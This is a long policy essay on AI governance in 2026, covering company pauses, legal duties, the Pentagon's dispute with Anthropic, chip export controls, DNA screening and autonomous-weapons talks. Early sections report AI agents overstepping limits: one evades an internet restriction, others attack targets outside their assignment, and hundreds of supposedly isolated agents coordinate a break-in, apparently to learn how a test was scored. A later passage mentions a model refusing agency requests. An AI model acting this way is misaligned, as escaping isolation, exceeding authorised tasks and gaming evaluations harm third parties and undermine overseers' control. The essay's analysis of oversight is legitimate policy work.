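Companies can act quickly. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within five days it had also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself even when doing so is expensive. But Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause just as quickly, without a vote or a hearing.

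Developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and agencies struggle to match their salaries. But this expertise doesn't qualify a company to decide how much risk the public should bear, and outsiders can also test models well if they get access. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulations with a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra after the company had switched off its cyber safeguards. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. By then OpenAI had been releasing Astra for more than three weeks, although with safeguards that the simulations left out.

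Companies' access to their own systems has been less of an advantage than supporters suggest. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had full access to its systems but concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

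Anthropic had similar trouble. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

Both companies responded seriously, but only after their agents had broken into other people's computers. Outsiders also hear mainly about the pauses that companies announce, and have no comparable list of cases where a company saw worrying test results and did not pause.

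### The law after the Hugging Face break-in

Few legal duties applied to OpenAI. SB 53's reporting duty and the main US hacking law probably didn't cover the break-in. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but it largely excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so whether it applied would depend partly on which model the agents used. Hugging Face could in principle have sued for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

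OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on 26 August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. METR could investigate because OpenAI cooperated, but the FTC and a Senate committee can demand documents from a company that refuses to cooperate.

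### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In theory, a company's limits on its customers can also restrain a government. The most serious test so far began with Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon, which had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened.

Anthropic's military terms were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

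That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

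On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He also raised the alternative of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The court pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

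Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The four-page memo justifying the designation was dated 2 March, and the formal designation was dated 3 March. On 4 March, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

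Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and blocked the government's measures while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

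The final rulings also differed.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
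| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Made the designation unlawful | Harmless error |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Lawfare recounts that Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. Lin held that the statute didn't fit a supplier that openly argued over its terms. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair process. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's order had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

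The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had not acted in bad faith, but held that FASCSA doesn't require bad faith. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They cited evidence that Claude had refused requests at one agency and that Anthropic had questioned a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

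Lin had given the same evidence much less weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Still, a commander could reasonably worry that a model trained to refuse some requests might refuse one in combat. That worry justifies testing the model or buying a different one, but it is much harder to see how it justified Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The California injunction still blocks that ban.

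On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court did not appear to have decided by early December.

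Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Contractors have to remove those products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. By the California court's account, the limits at issue were narrower.

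### What a contract term can do to a government

Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits by itself. The California court found that they were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of imposing them, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. If an officer had used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

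The limits also covered only one company's product. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", but his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the business, so the memo is weak evidence about them. Either way, a government that can choose among suppliers can avoid a contract term it dislikes, without breaking it, by buying from a company that doesn't ask for it.

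Lin's ruling protects a supplier from punishment for criticising the government, but leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to propose a restriction, because refusing a contract term can now be enough to get it excluded. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars; a smaller company might have given in at once.

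The government's best argument is that voters didn't elect Amodei. Hegseth objected to a company holding a "veto" over military operations, and Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, it would be a poor way to make decisions in a war. But the argument is about who should set the limits, and Congress, which is elected, could set them by law. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and no supplier would have to risk its business to insist on that limit.

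Anthropic's terms may have had some influence on Congress. Within months of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, senators proposed legal limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a Senate committee adopted part of them. So far, Anthropic's refusal seems to have drawn attention to the lack of such a law more than it has restrained the Pentagon.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, each company promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety.

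Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it directly. Congress has not passed a law that requires companies to keep these promises, sets a penalty or gives an official the right to inspect. A court would probably not treat the accord as a contract, since an ordinary contract requires each side to give something in exchange. The new Super Intelligence Force will presumably oversee the accord, but it cannot make a company hand over an audit.

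A president can informally press a company, for example by withholding contracts. But relying on such pressure is risky because officials can also use it against a company they think is too cautious, as the Anthropic dispute shows.

Existing law might make some of these promises enforceable indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when firms broke their published privacy policies. It would have to show that a broken safety promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. A promise to have "internal controls" is also so vague that it is easy to keep. Investors can sue over false statements too, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Such lawsuits compensate shareholders for their losses, which may have little to do with the harm to anyone else.

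### Why companies ask for laws

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

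Competition gives companies a legitimate reason to want rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cost a developer $1 billion in delayed sales and $4 billion in customers lost to competitors that carried on, and that the developer valued the reduction in its own risk at $2 billion. It would not pause alone, because the cost would be $5 billion. It would accept a rule that made every competitor pause too, because it would lose no customers to them and the cost would fall to $1 billion. Anthropic's decision to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors fits this pattern. Companies also can't easily agree among themselves to pause, since competitors who jointly limit what they sell may violate antitrust law. A statute could require them all to pause or permit them to make such an agreement.

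The less flattering explanation is that companies want rules that suit them. A national law could override stricter state laws, and mandatory DNA screening would mostly burden DNA suppliers. An established developer can also afford audits more easily than a new competitor can. A company may have both motives, so it is more useful to look at what each proposal would force its supporters to do. By that standard, OpenAI's reported support for the FRONTIER Act's embedded evaluators (Reuters) is more convincing than its support for the biological data bills.

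An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see tests and internal records before a model's release. This could correct one weakness of published summaries, which is that the company chooses what to include. But if the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose the evaluator, redact the report (as Anthropic did with METR's), or end the visit. Evaluators also can't stop a release unless a contract or statute gives them that power.

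### Turning a promise into a duty

A legislature can make a company's promise enforceable without writing the technical details itself, as California did when it required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows the limits of that method. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when the company dropped its pledge to pause, but the law only requires a company to publish and justify such a change. A stricter law could require notice, say 90 days, before a weaker policy took effect, so that officials and competitors had time to object. It could also set a minimum for every policy, such as a duty to keep a model's full cyber abilities from the public once the model passes a certain test.

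A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. A minimum standard reduces this problem, since even the vaguest policy would have to include it. The standard would need updating, but companies could go further in their own policies in the meantime.

For military uses, Congress could do the equivalent by putting a supplier's limit into law, as the Senate committee's text would partly do for domestic surveillance. Congress could also amend FASCSA so that officials can't treat a domestic company as a security risk merely because it refuses a contract term. The amendment would protect suppliers that set limits, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy from them.

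## How far national laws reach across borders

A US law that bound the Pentagon and every American AI company would leave foreign armies and companies free to do what it prohibited. Critics of national laws conclude that banning a weapon, model or material that people can get abroad only moves the activity to another country.

That conclusion holds only if the foreign version is about as good, the buyer can obtain it, and the country that passed the law has no influence over the foreign supplier. Offenders also can't always escape a law by moving abroad. The US ban on biological weapons applies to American citizens anywhere, so an American who made one overseas would still commit a federal crime.

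### Models that anyone can download

The objection is strongest for software, which people can easily copy across a border, as the US government learned from its encryption controls. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. So if a US law made American companies block requests for help with hacking, a determined user might get similar help from a foreign model within about half a year.

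Such a delay helps if defenders use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with early access repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. About 520 flaws would remain for attackers to find after four months, and about 320 after seven. The same delay helps less in biology, where defences take longer to build. The new US policy on DNA screening, for example, takes 340 days to come fully into effect.

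A government can block a foreign company's service more easily than its published model weights. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the company's open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European office or assets.

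The United States no longer has a general export rule for the weights of advanced AI models. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden-era control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Chips that a company can rent

Advanced AI chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. US export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict what a factory in Taiwan sells to China.

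An exporter has to check a chip's performance, its destination, its buyer and its intended use against the Commerce Department's rules. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to BIS, the department's export-control office, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

The US controls on AI chips date from October 2022, and companies soon found ways around them. The original rule limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made a version for China that stayed under the limit, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of those chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the technical test in 2023 and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese companies from buying through intermediaries.

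Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that companies based in China needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, because the data centre kept the chips.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later takes on such a customer. A supplier can't avoid the rule by asking no questions. It is presumed to know about a prohibited use if the data centre withholds information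 about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If 750 of them ran at 40% of that speed for a year, they would perform

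750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a Chinese company that stayed below the limit would struggle to train a frontier model this way. But 750 chips are more than enough to run a published model. The rule therefore restricts large developers but does almost nothing to stop a private attacker, who needs only a few chips. It doesn't stop small drones either. Ukrainian intelligence said the Russian V2U munition used a Chinese minicomputer with a type of Nvidia module sold for robots.

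The rule is a regulation, so a later administration could weaken it. Two bills would give Congress a larger role:

- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips directly, wherever the chips are.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review certain chip sales to China and other rivals, and to block them by a joint resolution. It followed President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

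The president could veto a resolution blocking a sale, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities to stop the sale. Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### Smuggling and the evidence on effect

Smugglers have probably moved many chips to China despite the controls. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is almost 190 times the number of H100s that the new limit on renting allows, though the wide range shows how little anyone knows about the trade.

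Enforcement also depends on officials' willingness to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Asia, on a list of companies suspected of smuggling US technology to China. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, relaying a report in *The National*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted after a classified warning about Megaspeed in May. The smuggling is unproven, but if the suspicions are right, the department already had the legal power it needed and did not use it.

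It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which is good evidence that the controls had some effect. But after four years of controls, the Chinese models in the UK test were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Without the controls, they might have caught up completely, or the gap might have been about the same. Chip shortages could also limit how many copies of a model a company can run more than they limit the model's capabilities. The controls have given China another reason to develop its own chips, which could eventually make the controls less effective.

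### Foreign DNA suppliers and the biological treaty

About 34% of known suppliers of synthetic DNA are in China, so an American screening law can't make every supplier check its orders. Supporters of such laws argue that a large market's rules still spread abroad, because a foreign company that has to screen orders from the United States or Europe may find it easier to screen all its orders.

As an invented example, suppose a supplier has annual sales of $10 million and screening every order would cost it about $200,000 a year. If it made 35% of its sales in the United States, it would probably pay for screening to protect that $3.5 million. If it made only 1% there, or $100,000, it would do better to give up those customers. Making market access depend on screening therefore works well on large exporters and badly on small suppliers with mostly local customers. GenScript, which has major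 plants in China, helped found the industry's screening consortium in 2009, long before any law required it to screen.

Even a supplier that pays for screening software may not apply every check everywhere. Running the software on orders from other countries costs little, but employees still have to verify each customer. A foreign supplier could verify only customers in countries that require it.

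A contagious pathogen made abroad could reach a country even if that country screened DNA orders perfectly. A national law on DNA orders therefore lowers the risk from attackers who buy in that country or who buy from suppliers that want to sell there, but leaves the risk from other attackers to other governments.

The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prevent the making of biological weapons on their territory, so it could in principle oblige governments to require screening. But it doesn't mention screening, and it still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a verification protocol before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In December 2022 members set up a working group to consider verification again, but it missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The next review conference is due no later than 2027.

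In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. AI might help to find suspicious patterns in purchases, publications or satellite images, but inspectors would still have to enter a laboratory to learn what was being made there. The convention's members have never agreed to routine inspections, and without them a treaty can't rule out another programme like the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

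### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A law that binds a country's armed forces applies wherever they fight, and it can prevent wrongful strikes by those forces whatever other armies do. It can't stop a foreign army from using the same weapon, so governments have tried to agree on common rules.

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains. If each member had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). States do not decide independently, but the calculation shows why texts get weaker as a deadline approaches.

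A group of experts finished three years of work shortly before the November 2026 review conference. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but says a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee.

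At the review conference, which ended on 21 November, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compares reports by Reuters, the Guardian and others.

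| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
| The conference's president | Two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| France and Germany | Negotiations on an instrument; Germany would accept a binding one |
| United States | Five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument |
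| Russia | No binding rules |
| Agreed result | Two years to "elaborate" an instrument, by consensus, with its legal status left open |

Russia did most to obstruct the conference. According to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had stalled deliberately while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept.

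News reports disagree about France and Germany. The Guardian listed them among the countries that resisted a binding law, while the American broadcaster NPR counted them among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to agree on one. Official statements suggest a position in between. In November 2025, both joined a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for 42 members of the convention. The paper said these members were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on "an instrument", but never called that instrument legally binding. After the 2026 conference, Germany's foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that all members could accept, but did not rule out supporting a different mandate (Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a report by heise online). Germany was therefore willing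 to accept binding rules but did not insist on them. France's position was probably similar, because it promotes the same approach to the rules, but the evidence is thinner.

Britain has been less willing to commit itself. It did not join the 42 states' position when they first set it out in September 2025, as Moyes (2025) notes in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

France, Germany and many others favour a two-tier approach that would ban weapons humans can't control and restrict the design and use of other autonomous weapons. Head Topics reports criticism that the experts' September text doesn't require weapons to be traceable, predictable and reliable. The text also omits AI that selects targets for humans to approve, so it would not address cases where an operator has ten seconds to review each recommendation.

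The United States argues that the law of war already applies and that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. The CCW's record gives little support to the second claim, a version of the pacing problem, because non-binding texts need consensus there too. Members began discussing these weapons in 2014, took until 2019 to endorse eleven general guiding principles, and have given themselves until 2028 to work out an instrument. A non-binding text would still be easier for each government to adopt because it wouldn't need ratification. In the United States, a treaty normally needs 67 votes in the Senate.

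### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) objected that a ban would do little if the countries that joined it made no such weapons.

The landmine treaty offers some evidence against that objection. The United States never joined it, but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. The treaty may not have caused that change, and in 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Several European members have since withdrawn because of Russian threats, as The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* mentions. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly influence some non-members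 in peacetime but lose members that expect a war.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun a narrower effort, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House announced after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026 and that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups.

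Much about the US-China AI dialogue and incident channel is still undecided. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents it would cover. In November, Bessent said the dialogue had been established and the channel was being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the planned November round had happened.

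A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would depend on national laws. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring major companies to report serious incidents to it. The US government can't warn China about an escaped AI agent if a company has kept the escape secret. Congress has not passed such a requirement, though the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act would create one.

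### Whether restraint helps rivals

The racing argument against national restrictions has four premises:

1. Rival states are developing the same capabilities.
2. A legal restriction would slow the country that adopts it.
3. Its rivals would not restrict themselves in return.
4. Falling behind would be more dangerous than leaving the capability unrestricted.

Competition with rival states, which are certainly developing autonomous weapons and frontier models, is hardly a reason to leave private misuse unrestricted. A chatbot that helps a poisoner gives the United States no advantage over China, and both governments have reasons to stop someone from releasing a pathogen. Screening DNA orders or banning possession of biological weapons wouldn't deprive a democratic army of anything it would want.

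How much a law slows a country depends on what it requires. Keeping records of how software selected a target takes some money and storage, but a ban on drones that choose their own targets could be a serious handicap when an enemy jams radio signals. A 60-day review before a model's release would last half as long as a four-month lead. But the developer could continue its research during the review, and the government could allow its own forces to use the model, so the country would not necessarily lose 60 days of progress. A restriction on publishing weights could protect a lead, because rivals could no longer download the model.

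Since 2023 China has required its companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the government. In Geneva, according to the Guardian, China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Such a protocol may not restrict China much if it follows China's 2018 proposal, which would ban only weapons that meet several conditions, including being impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon.

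The strongest case for the third premise is that a rival might promise restraint and cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. Even imperfect inspections could make an agreement worthwhile. Suppose, with invented values, that a state gains 3 if both sides keep an agreement and 1 if both race. If it cheats, it gains 4 if nobody notices and 1 if its rival finds out and starts racing too. If the probability of discovery is *p*, a cheating state gains 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p* on average. When *p* is more than one-third, that is less than the 3 it gains if both sides keep the agreement.

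Inspectors might well achieve that for large data centres, which are hard to hide, but probably not for drones whose settings an army can change after the inspectors leave. The calculation also assumes that the state cares only about its average result. A government that feared losing a war because of one undiscovered violation would demand much better odds.

Whether falling behind is worse than having no restriction depends on the capability. An army with slower drones could lose a battle. But a country that is first to deploy AI agents it can't reliably control risks having the first serious accident, and its rivals may learn from that accident without suffering it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Chip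 controls could widen the gap. With a longer lead, the United States would risk less by taking time to test a model before release, but the export rules don't require companies to use the extra time that way.
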